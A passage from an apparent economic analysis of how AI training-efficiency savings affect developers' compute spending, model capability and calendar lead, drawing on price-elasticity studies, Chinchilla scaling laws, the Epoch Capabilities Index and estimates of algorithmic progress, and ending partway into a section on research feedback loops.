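Economists have estimated how demand for cloud computing and AI models responds to price. Hull and Sattath collect the cloud estimates. The oldest is an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013. A recent study gives average elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of rented machines, and another gives about 0.5. The estimates fit the pattern of a maturing market, but they don't prove that demand has become less responsive, because they use different methods.

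In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate short-run price elasticities of demand for AI models at just above 1. They use records from Microsoft's Azure and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and conclude that the scope for the Jevons paradox is limited. With an elasticity of 1.1, for example, halving the price would raise total spending by only 7%.

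Lisk (2026), who also studies OpenRouter, shows how sensitive such a result can be to one assumption. To estimate demand, he has to assume the size of the potential market, including people who currently buy nothing, which he can't observe directly. The average elasticity is about 0.78 if he assumes a market 2 times a reference size, so a price cut lowers spending, but about 1.10 if he assumes 1.5 times, so a price cut raises it. His elasticities also include customers who switch from one group of models to another, so demand for AI as a whole is probably less responsive to price than they suggest.

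*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, also finds that demand is inelastic overall. The exceptions are some very cheap and fast models, which customers began to use for so many more tasks that total use rose sharply. Demand can therefore be inelastic on average even when one part of the market shows a Jevons paradox.

| Source | What customers were buying | Elasticity |
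|---|---|---|
| Studies collected by Hull and Sattath | Rented cloud machines | About 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Use of AI models, short run | Just above 1 |
| Lisk | Use of AI models through OpenRouter | 0.78 or 1.10, depending on the assumed market size |
| *State of AI* | Use of AI models through OpenRouter | Below 1 overall, higher for some cheap models |

None of these is an estimate of ε for training, because they describe customers rather than developers. But customers' behavior affects what developers spend on training, and one finding supports Amodei's view of what customers want. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a talk by Fradkin on the same project, reports that the average price customers paid stayed fairly flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell. Many customers evidently chose better models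 over lower prices.

For the hypothetical method that doubles training efficiency, an ε between 0.5 and 1.2 would change a $100 million budget to between $71 million and $115 million. This is a reasonable working range for a developer that can buy as much compute as it wants, but its limits come from related markets. This evidence supports the claim that budgets stay about the same better than the claim that they rise.

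The 40% rise in H100 rental prices that SemiAnalysis reports for 2026 can't narrow the range. Suppose the supply of chips was fixed and training efficiency tripled that year. If the efficiency gain caused the entire price rise, ε would be about 1.4. But an ε of 1 fits equally well if other causes raised demand for chips by 40%, and an ε of 0.5 fits if they doubled demand. Revenue from new AI products could easily have raised demand that much.

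### Data that would identify ε

To estimate ε properly, a researcher needs to know what a developer would have spent without the saving. Let R be its actual spending divided by that amount. Rearranging the spending formula gives

ε = 1 + ln(R) / ln(m).

Suppose two similar developers both planned to raise their training budgets by 10%, but one discovered a method that doubles efficiency and raised its budget by 30% instead. R is then 1.30/1.10, or about 1.18, which gives an ε of about 1.24.

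Large savings are much more useful than small ones for estimating ε. When m = 2, a 10% error in the researcher's estimate of R puts ε off by about 0.14. With a 1% saving like AlphaEvolve's, the same error would put ε off by nearly 10.

Competition between developers can distort the comparison. In the three-developer contest, the one with an exclusive method spent $108 million and each rival cut its spending to $72 million. A researcher who used a rival as the baseline would calculate an R of 1.5 and an ε of about 1.6, although spending in that model doesn't change when everyone has the method. The researcher has to either use a comparison group of developers that aren't competing for the same customers or model the rivalry.

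The most useful evidence would be a developer's budgets from before it found a more efficient training method, along with the revised versions. A researcher would also need to know how much compute the method saved at full scale, how many chip-hours the developer used, what it paid for them, and whether it could have bought more. The records would have to cover several years, long enough for the developer to be able to renegotiate its compute contracts.

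DeepSeek's publication of V3's methods was close to a natural experiment, because it gave a compute saving on a known date to laboratories that hadn't already discovered them. Comparing how these laboratories and those that already had the methods revised their budgets could give an estimate of ε, but only the laboratories know which group they were in.

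## Converting effective compute into capability

A developer that reinvests a saving gets more effective compute, but its customers pay for what a model can do. Researchers have good equations for predicting loss from compute, but are much less certain how loss translates into performance on useful tasks.

### How loss falls with compute

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the final losses to the equation

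L = L₀ + a/N^x + b/D^y.

- L₀ is the *irreducible loss*. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss.
- a/N^x is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N.
- b/D^y is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, D.

The last two terms together are the *reducible loss*, which depends on compute through N and D. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a larger model has to train on less text. The best split between N and D can be derived in three steps.

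1. Suppose the developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the data by 1%. The first term falls by x% of its size and the second rises by y% of its size. At the best split these changes cancel, so x × a/N^x = y × b/D^y.
2. Combining this with C ≈ 6ND makes N proportional to C^(y/(x+y)) and D proportional to C^(x/(x+y)).
3. Putting these back into the equation makes both terms, and therefore the reducible loss, proportional to C^(−z), where z = xy/(x+y).

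Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and refitted the equation. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that the paper had rounded the exponent y from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to bias its predictions. The table uses the unrounded 2022 values. Its last five rows are calculated from the parameters.

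| | 2022 values | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| a and x (model size) | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.0 and 0.3478 |
| b and y (data) | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.4 and 0.3658 |
| z | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.225 | 0.157 |
| Fall in reducible loss from 1% more compute | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Fall from 2x | 10% | 12% |
| Fall from 10x | 30% | 34% |

The re-estimate is the better choice because it implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, which agrees with two other methods in the 2022 paper. The original fit implied about 70. The choice of fit makes little difference for a doubling of compute. On the 2024 values, a doubling lowers the model's total loss from about 1.97 to 1.96, a much smaller change in percentage terms than the change in its reducible loss.

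The exponent also depends on the models and data. The small transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* had a z of only 0.093, so the fall from a doubling would be about 6%.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

Before 2022, developers mostly used additional compute to make models larger. The standard advice for a tenfold increase in compute was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. Most of the largest models had trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2, and tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher.

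| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU, exam-style questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, a varied set of reasoning and language tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla is close to a real example of the hypothetical method that doubles training efficiency. On the 2024 parameters, a balanced run could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with roughly half the compute, so m was about 2 (or above 3 on the 2022 parameters). The developer instead used the full original compute budget and gained 7.6 points on MMLU.

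This is the cleanest historical case of reinvestment at a fixed budget, but Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and a different mix of data, so the new balance may not account for all 7.6 points. The researchers also fixed the budget to test their theory, so the case shows what reinvestment can achieve, but not that companies choose to reinvest.

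Chinchilla's smaller size also made it much cheaper to run. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that the original guidance of about 20 tokens per parameter holds, but that guidance only minimizes loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers have since gone further, deliberately training on far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that costs less to serve.

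Developers can pass a training saving on to customers as cheaper service by training a smaller model. On the 2024 parameters, a developer starting from a balanced model could use a doubling in efficiency to train a model about a third the size with the same loss, although it would need nearly six times as much training text.

### From loss to tasks

A smooth fall in loss can look like a sudden jump in ability, because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a simple model. A model with reducible loss ℓ gets a token right with probability of about e^(−ℓ). If errors are independent, it gets n tokens in a row right with probability e^(−nℓ). The table applies this to a model with a reducible loss of 0.157, using the 2024 exponents.

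| Correct tokens needed | Success at the start | With 2x compute | With 10x | With 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 87% | 90% | 93% |
| 10 | 21% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 13% |

A doubling adds about 4 percentage points on the 10-token task and less than 1 on the 30-token task, though the loss falls by the same amount in both cases. These percentages are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and a question can have many acceptable answers. But they explain why benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, with little progress at first, then rapid gains, then little room left to improve. The same saving can therefore produce a large gain on one benchmark and almost none on another.

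The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*).

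To find how capability rises with compute, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since those in a family share the same methods. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart, so one unit is worth about 24 index points, and a doubling adds

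0.168 × ln 2 × 24 ≈ 2.8 points.

Ho and colleagues also relate capability to a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The table combines their two estimates and assumes that the multiplier holds at full scale.

| More effective compute | Index points gained | Range across the Llama families | Time horizon |
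|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.6% longer |
| 2x | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.3 | 1.5x as long |
| 10x | 9 | 7 to 11 | 4x as long |

More recent index scores give a similar result. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Llama 2-70B scores 15.2 points above Llama 2-7B, and Llama 3.1-405B scores 13.6 points above Llama 3.1-8B. Meta trained the models in each family on about the same amount of text, so compute was roughly proportional to size. A doubling of compute therefore corresponds to 4.6 points in the first family and 2.4 in the second. We use a working estimate of 3 points per doubling, with a range of 2 to 5 that covers all of these figures.

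The estimate is a rough guide for today's leading models because it comes from models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024, before developers widely trained models to reason at length. Epoch AI has far less data on the training compute of closed models, so it can't easily repeat the comparison for them. Ho and colleagues also assume that a doubling adds the same capability at every scale. Their benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, so a developer whose customers want something else could gain more or less than the index suggests.

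### Diminishing returns

Each doubling of compute removes a fixed share of the remaining reducible loss, so later doublings lower the loss by less. With the 2024 parameters, doubling Gopher's compute lowers the loss by 0.018, but after a hundredfold increase the next doubling lowers it by only 0.008. On this view, reinvested savings will eventually make little difference.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a paper from MIT (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), builds this into a model of competition between a leading developer whose spending grows 3.6x a year and a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4x a year and algorithms that improve 2.8x. By the paper's formula, the leader's advantage in loss grows for about 3.3 years after the two start from the same budget, then shrinks.

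Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from released models is mixed. Among models sold within a fixed price range, the best have been catching up with the overall leaders on a harder version of MMLU. When they used model size as a stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared constant or even growing. They also say their argument may not apply to reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which can teach a model more than how to imitate human text.

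Fogelson and colleagues, including all three of those authors, have since shown that the conclusion depends on the measure. The gap closes if the score has a ceiling, as with handwritten digit recognition, but may last or grow if it doesn't. They give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so models that rarely make mistakes will all seem much the same to her. The other wants to give the AI the longest possible job and will keep benefiting from better models.

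The choice of measure also determines whether a developer should spend more when training gets cheaper. If the value of a model is proportional to its time horizon, value rises as a power β of compute, and ε = 1/(1 − β). Two estimates of β give very different answers:

- In a model where each step of a task can fail independently, the time horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate per step. If that error rate falls in line with the reducible loss, β is between 0.155 and 0.178, and ε is about 1.2.
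- Ho and colleagues' fit between capability and time horizon implies a β of about 0.62, and ε is about 2.6.

The first estimate suggests that spending rises modestly after a saving, and the second suggests that it rises very sharply. But a model that can work for twice as long may not be worth twice as much, and estimates of customer demand for AI models and cloud computing fit the first estimate better. Diminishing returns in loss therefore do not refute Amodei's claim.

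### Scarce data

A developer that keeps the best balance between model size and training data needs about 1.4 times as much text when it doubles its compute, and about 3.2 times as much when it increases compute tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a balanced model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, and they expected more data to help only if it was high-quality.

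The equation gives an estimate of how much a shortage of text would hurt. Suppose a developer with a balanced model can't get more text, so it puts all its additional compute into a larger model.

| Increase in compute | Fall in reducible loss with more data | Fall with no new data |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12% | 11% |
| 10x | 34% | 28% |
| 100x | 56% | 41% |

A data shortage barely reduces the value of the first doubling, but it reduces the value of each further doubling more. After a hundredfold increase with no new text, another doubling would cut the remaining reducible loss by less than 4%. Scarce data is therefore a strong reason not to reinvest many savings in a row, but only a weak reason not to reinvest one. The larger models would also cost more to serve.

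Savings from methods that let a model learn more from each token also ease the shortage of text, while savings from a faster kernel don't. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research showing that with better data, the optimal number of tokens per parameter is lower. Synthetic data could also help, but these equations can't be used to estimate how much, because Hoffmann and colleagues tested only models that saw each piece of text at most once.

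### Reinforcement learning

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that adding compute to reinforcement learning improves a model much less than adding it to pre-training. He started from a chart that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Letting the model think for 100 times longer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute.

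Ord combined this with estimates of how longer thinking compares with larger training runs, and concluded that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take roughly a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Developers had made large gains cheaply because they started with so little reinforcement learning. Once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, increasing reinforcement learning spending another tenfold multiplies the cost of the whole run by 5.5.

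On Ord's figures, doubling the effective compute for reinforcement learning is equivalent to a 1.26x increase in pre-training compute, which gains about 0.9 index points, compared with 2.8 for doubling pre-training compute. But a developer can use savings from reinforcement learning to do more pre-training. Suppose the two stages use equal compute and a new method makes reinforcement learning twice as efficient. Moving the freed quarter of the run's compute to pre-training would increase pre-training compute by 50% and gain about 1.6 points, as long as there is enough data for the additional pre-training.

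His numbers are also uncertain. He read the slopes from charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and most of the charts show scores on mathematics tests, which can't rise above 100%. The slopes describe methods from 2024 and 2025, and a better method could change them.

The evidence since then doesn't show the slowdown Ord expected. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, slightly faster than its average of 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Before that, it had risen by about 6 points a year. This is good evidence that progress as a whole did not stall, but it doesn't refute his claim about reinforcement learning, because developers also let their models think for longer and trained new base models, and the index can't separate these effects.

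### Savings too small to detect

The 90% intervals for the leading models on the index extend about 3 points in each direction. If the errors for two models are independent, their scores must differ by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from measurement error. At 2.8 points per doubling, that requires roughly three times as much effective compute. A smaller difference might be detectable, because the models are scored on many of the same tests and their errors are probably not fully independent. However, earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks, according to Globaia, which charts the index on its website.

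| Saving | Expected gain on the index | Could an outsider detect it in a released model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, like AlphaEvolve's | 0.04 points | No |
| 2x | 2.8 points | Borderline |
| 10x | 9 points | Yes, but other changes could explain the gain |

A 1% saving would be impractical to detect even with a larger benchmark. On the illustrative 10-token task, the saving raises the success rate by about 0.06 percentage points. Distinguishing that from chance would take about 4 million questions, compared with about 800 for a doubling of effective compute.

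Loss is a more sensitive measure. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for the number of tokens an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts text better, with a 5% chance of error. The number is about 9,500 for a 1% saving and about 145 for a doubling. These are best-case figures, because the observer must see the probability each model assigns to every token, and the formula ignores random differences between training runs. Those differences could easily exceed the 0.0003 reduction in loss from a 1% saving.

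The developer can get much better evidence of a saving as small as AlphaEvolve's by timing the training run than by testing the finished model. An outsider would see a clear difference in the model only if the developer combined about 110 such savings and reinvested them all.

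## Valuing a one-time saving in money and time

A saving can be valued in dollars or in days of progress, and a change that raises one value can lower the other. The calculations below assume that the stronger model doesn't speed up research or bring in revenue for more training.

### Level and growth

Suppose a developer's effective compute grows 15x a year, and the developer finds a method that doubles training efficiency. Its effective compute doubles once, but next year's run will still be 15 times as large as this year's, because that growth comes from additional chips and further improvements, which the new method doesn't affect. To grow faster, the developer would have to keep finding extra doublings.

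| Time from the start | No new method | One doubling at the start | An extra doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15x | 30x | 30x |
| 2 years | 225x | 450x | 900x |
| 3 years | 3,375x | 6,750x | 27,000x |

A single doubling keeps the developer exactly 2x ahead of its original path, whereas a doubling every year puts it 8x ahead after three years.

After the first year the two developers look identical, so an outsider can easily mistake a higher level for faster growth. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers one such explanation for a sudden improvement in Anthropic's models, that the company may have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. This would bring future capabilities forward, but the company couldn't keep repeating it.

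### Converting a multiplier into days

Let g be the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor of effective compute. Without the saving, effective compute at time t is E₀ × e^(gt). We can calculate how much time the saving is worth in three steps.

1. The developer keeps to its planned budget and reinvests the whole saving, so its effective compute becomes m × E₀ × e^(gt).
2. Because m = e^(ln m), this equals E₀ × e^(g × (t + ln(m)/g)).
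3. That is the amount the developer would otherwise have had ln(m)/g years later.

The *calendar value* of the saving is therefore ln(m)/g years, where m is 1/0.99 for a 1% saving. The planned budget can rise from year to year, as long as the saving doesn't change it.

| Growth of effective compute | g | 1% saving | Doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15x a year (5x physical compute, 3x algorithms) | 2.71 | 1.4 days | 93 days |
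| 3x a year (algorithms only) | 1.10 | 3.3 days | 230 days |

If the saving changes spending, effective compute rises by a factor of m^ε instead of m, and the calendar value becomes ε × ln(m)/g. With ε between 0.5 and 1.2, a doubling is worth 47 to 112 days in the first row. For a developer that can't buy more chips, ε is 1 because the saving raises effective compute by a factor of m.

The developer could also use the saving to finish its run early. For a run as long as GPT-4.5's, doubling efficiency would save 45 to 82 days. Reinvesting the saving in a larger run would gain 93 days if effective compute grows 15x a year. Reinvesting therefore gives the developer a larger lead, but customers wait longer for the new model.

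The same conversion works for any measure that grows steadily. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that faster progress from reinforcement learning would make models' time horizons about 10 times as long as they would otherwise have been, and equates this to about two years of ordinary progress. With ordinary growth of 3–4x a year, ln(10)/g gives 1.7 to 2.1 years.

### Current growth rates

Researchers know the growth rate of physical compute fairly well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts it at 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a doubling is worth 102 days at 4x growth and 88 days at 6x.

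Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2–6x a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3x for pre-training and of 3.5x and 10x for training as a whole. The 10x is Anson Ho's best guess in his guide for Epoch AI, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16x to 60x for recent models. At the low end, one figure in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) implies only 1.09x.

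| Yearly algorithmic progress | Basis | Value of a doubling if physical compute grows 5x a year | Value if physical compute is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09x | Tadepalli, improvements that don't depend on scale | 149 days | 7.7 years |
| 3x | Pre-training trend, 2012 to 2023 | 93 days | 230 days |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 74 days | 141 days |
| 10x | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 65 days | 110 days |
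| 60x | MIRI, highest estimate | 44 days | 62 days |

A 1% saving is worth about 1/69 as much as a doubling in every row. The disagreement about algorithms matters less while physical compute is growing quickly. The 5x growth in compute already accounts for much of g, so the value of a doubling varies by a factor of about 3, compared with about 45 when physical compute is flat.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a check that doesn't require an estimate of algorithmic progress. The top score rises by 14 points a year, and a doubling of effective compute adds about 3 points, so a doubling is worth about 78 days of progress. The range of 2 to 5 points per doubling gives 52 to 130 days. This check may understate the value, because some of the 14 points come from longer reasoning at inference rather than from training.

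The "flat" column assumes that developers use the same amount of physical compute every year, which is stricter than assuming a flat budget. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. A developer with a flat budget and 3x algorithmic progress would therefore grow its effective compute by about 4.5x a year. For that developer, a doubling would be worth 169 days and a 1% saving would be worth 2.4 days.

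A saving could soon be worth more calendar time if compute growth slows. Part of the 5x annual growth comes from training runs getting 1.4x longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. Without this source of growth, physical compute would grow about 3.6x a year, and a doubling would be worth about 200 days.

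The leading developers have also grown faster than the world's chip supply has, by using a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production once that share is large. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year. If training compute grew at that rate, a doubling would be worth 126 days of growth.

A one-time saving would be worth less time to a company that is progressing faster. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Globaia. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. If g has doubled from 2.71, a doubling of efficiency is worth about 47 days to Anthropic.

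### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

One reason is a lack of data. Researchers usually compare models that reached similar scores at different dates with different amounts of compute, but few developers disclose their training compute, and a comparison between just two models can give an absurd result. Ho mentions in a guide for Epoch AI that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year. The two companies' methods may have differed in quality all along.

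Statistical models can avoid such extreme results, but they also need assumptions. The 3x estimate assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Ho, who worked on that estimate, cites a criticism that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated because of this assumption.

Researchers also measure different kinds of progress. MIRI measures *catch-up* progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. For each capability level, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, then fits a line to their compute over time. The median of these lines is a 16x fall in compute per year, while an average weighted by the author's judgment is 60x.

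A developer that is catching up can use *distillation*, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In one early example, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute that trained the stronger model, so distillation looks like a very large efficiency gain. The leading developer has no stronger model to copy, so 60x is a poor estimate of g for it, but the figure is more useful for judging how long a lead lasts. A rival with flat compute whose efficiency improved 60x a year would close a twofold lead in about two months.

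Better data accounts for another part of the disagreement. Byrnes examines nanochat, a small model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough breakdown of this 600-fold fall:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
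| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Optimization for the particular chips and setup | 2.5x |
| Better training data | 8x |

Byrnes's factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show how the answer depends on definitions. Over seven years, the learning algorithms alone improve by 1.26x a year, while everything except hardware improves by 1.93x a year.

The most important disagreement for valuing a saving is about scale. Some methods help more in larger runs, so measured algorithmic efficiency can rise just because developers buy more compute. The 1.09x rate leaves out all of these gains, most improvements in data, and everything since 2023, so it is too low as an estimate of total progress. But 3x is probably too high if physical compute has stopped growing, which means 230 days may underestimate the value of a doubling.

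Tadepalli combines four estimates into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5x. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling price of running models, because the paper is about how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. Averaging only the three training estimates, one of which is for image recognition, gives 0.67, or about 1.9x a year.

### The value in money

A 1% saving is worth $5 million on a $500 million run and $50 million on a $5 billion run. Training costs are rising 3.5x a year, so a developer on that trend would go from the smaller run to the larger one in about 22 months. The saving would still be worth 1.4 days of calendar time, as long as g didn't change.

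The table compares two developers that each spend $500 million on a run today. Algorithms improve 3x a year for both.

| Budget | 1% of today's run | 1% of a run two years later | Calendar value of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $5 million | $5 million | 2.4 days |
| Growing 3.5x a year | $5 million | $61 million | 1.4 days |

As the budget grows, each percentage point of training costs more, so saving one is worth more money. But the growing budget also makes effective compute grow faster, so the developer would soon make the same gain without the saving.

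At 15x a year, effective compute grows about 0.74% a day. Gaining a day's lead by buying that much more training costs $3.7 million on a $500 million run and $37 million on a $5 billion run.

For a small saving, the cash value is a good estimate of the gain in profit whether or not the developer reinvests. If the developer had already chosen the most profitable budget, the last dollar it spent on training brought in about a dollar, so a $5 million saving is worth about the same whether it is kept or spent on the next run. A large saving can be worth more than its cash value. Halving the cost of a $500 million run frees $250 million, but if every doubling of compute adds the same value, the developer gains $500 million × ln 2, or about $347 million, by reinvesting. When chips are scarce, even a 1% saving can be worth more than its cash value, because the developer couldn't have bought the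 same compute at the current price.

Finding a saving can cost far less than it is worth on a large run. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. A 1% saving on a $500 million run is worth $5 million, or 2,000 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the return, because many improvements to a small model don't work on larger ones, and testing them there costs much more than the labor.

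### A continuing stream of savings

A developer that finds five independent 1.2x gains every year improves its efficiency by 1.2^5, or about 2.5x a year. If it finds five in one year and none afterward, it keeps the 2.5x gain, but its efficiency stops growing. When effective compute grows 15x a year, a single 1.2x gain is worth about 25 days of that growth.

Sustaining a 3x improvement each year takes about six such gains, or about 109 savings of 1%, which is one every 3.3 days. A 1% saving therefore has a calendar value of 3.3 days when only algorithms improve, because ordinary progress takes that long to deliver an equal gain.

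Real gains overlap, so five gains of 1.2x may not be enough to reach 2.5x a year. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave only about two-thirds of the expected gain when combined, measured on a logarithmic scale. With the same overlap, the five gains would give about 1.8x a year.

A single discovery can raise the growth rate for a while if its multiplier increases with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is training compute. With physical compute growing 5x a year, that advantage would grow by a factor of 5^0.39, or about 1.9, each year without any new discovery, until compute stopped growing.

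### Double counting against the trend

The measured trends already include ordinary savings, because developers achieved 3x a year by finding many improvements, some as small as AlphaEvolve's. A forecaster who adds 1% for AlphaEvolve to the 3x trend therefore counts the same kind of progress twice.

The formula ln(m)/g compares the world with a saving to the same world without it, so it gives the right value for a developer deciding whether to adopt a method. A forecaster needs to know whether the saving makes progress faster than the trend predicted. If the hypothetical doubling is one of the improvements that make up this year's 3x, the forecast shouldn't change. If all the year's improvements together give 4x instead of 3x, only the additional factor of 4/3 counts, and it puts the developer about 39 days ahead of the forecast.

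The same applies to a discovery that someone would soon have made anyway. If Google's engineers would have found the faster kernel three months later, AlphaEvolve put Gemini 1.4 days ahead for only those three months.

The same saving can also appear in both the hardware trend and the algorithmic trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a new chip that calculates with less precise numbers. A company's engineers adapt the training method so that the model still learns well, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. The company may describe this as algorithmic progress, while an outsider sees a chip that performs more operations per dollar. Counting the saving in both trends and multiplying them gives 1.69x, when the real gain is 1.3x.

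### When a saving ends

Engineers tune a kernel for a particular chip and for the sizes of the matrices in a particular model. When the developer replaces the chip or the model, the old kernel may be slower than a new standard version, or may not run at all. The saving then ends, and the developer returns to the path it would have followed without the saving, though models it has already trained keep their extra capability. Improvements such as a better balance between model size and training data depend less on the hardware and can last through several generations of chips.

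The gain from optimizing a single component is also limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% of the possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast. If effective compute grows 15x a year, even removing a component that takes 5% of a run would put the developer only about 7 days ahead.

The money saved depends on how long the method lasts. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on training, and a 1% saving applies to all of it.

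| How long the saving lasts | Total saved, flat spending | Total saved, spending growing 3.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $5 million | $10 million |
| 2 years | $10 million | $45 million |
| 3 years | $15 million | $167 million |

The developer saves money on every training run, but its lead in time doesn't grow. At a growth rate of 15x a year, it stays 1.4 days ahead for as long as the method works, whether that is one year or three. If Google has to find an equivalent kernel improvement for each new chip, each discovery preserves the 1.4-day lead rather than adding to it.

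## Adding feedback through research and revenue

The 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from a system that runs on Gemini models, so one generation of AI sped up the training of the next. A saving can feed back through research in this way, because a stronger model helps researchers find more improvements. It can also feed back through revenue, because a stronger model earns money that buys more compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the older example of computer chips, which power the tools engineers use to design better chips. Whether a loop makes progress accelerate depends on how large each improvement is relative to the one that led to it.

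### Elasticities along the research loop

Cunningham and colleagues model algorithmic progress as a chain of links. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength, and adding up the strengths of all the loops gives the total feedback elasticity, F.

Algorithmic efficiency affects the rate of further improvement by two routes. One is direct, since existing methods can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. The other runs through the model's capability:

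F = direct effect + (capability's response to efficiency × research's response to capability).

Suppose the direct effect is 0.1, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the rate of efficiency improvement by 0.8% (all three numbers are invented). The capability loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and F is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. A 1% saving therefore makes the developer's efficiency improve 0.5% faster.

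That isn't enough to maintain percentage growth, because a developer whose efficiency is 1% higher must add 1% more each year to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Progress therefore speeds up with fixed staff and compute only if F is above 1, which Cunningham and colleagues call *self-sustaining acceleration*. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research.

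### Whether a lead fades or grows

The effect of a one-time saving follows from the same model's definitions, although Cunningham and colleagues don't calculate it. Let g be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

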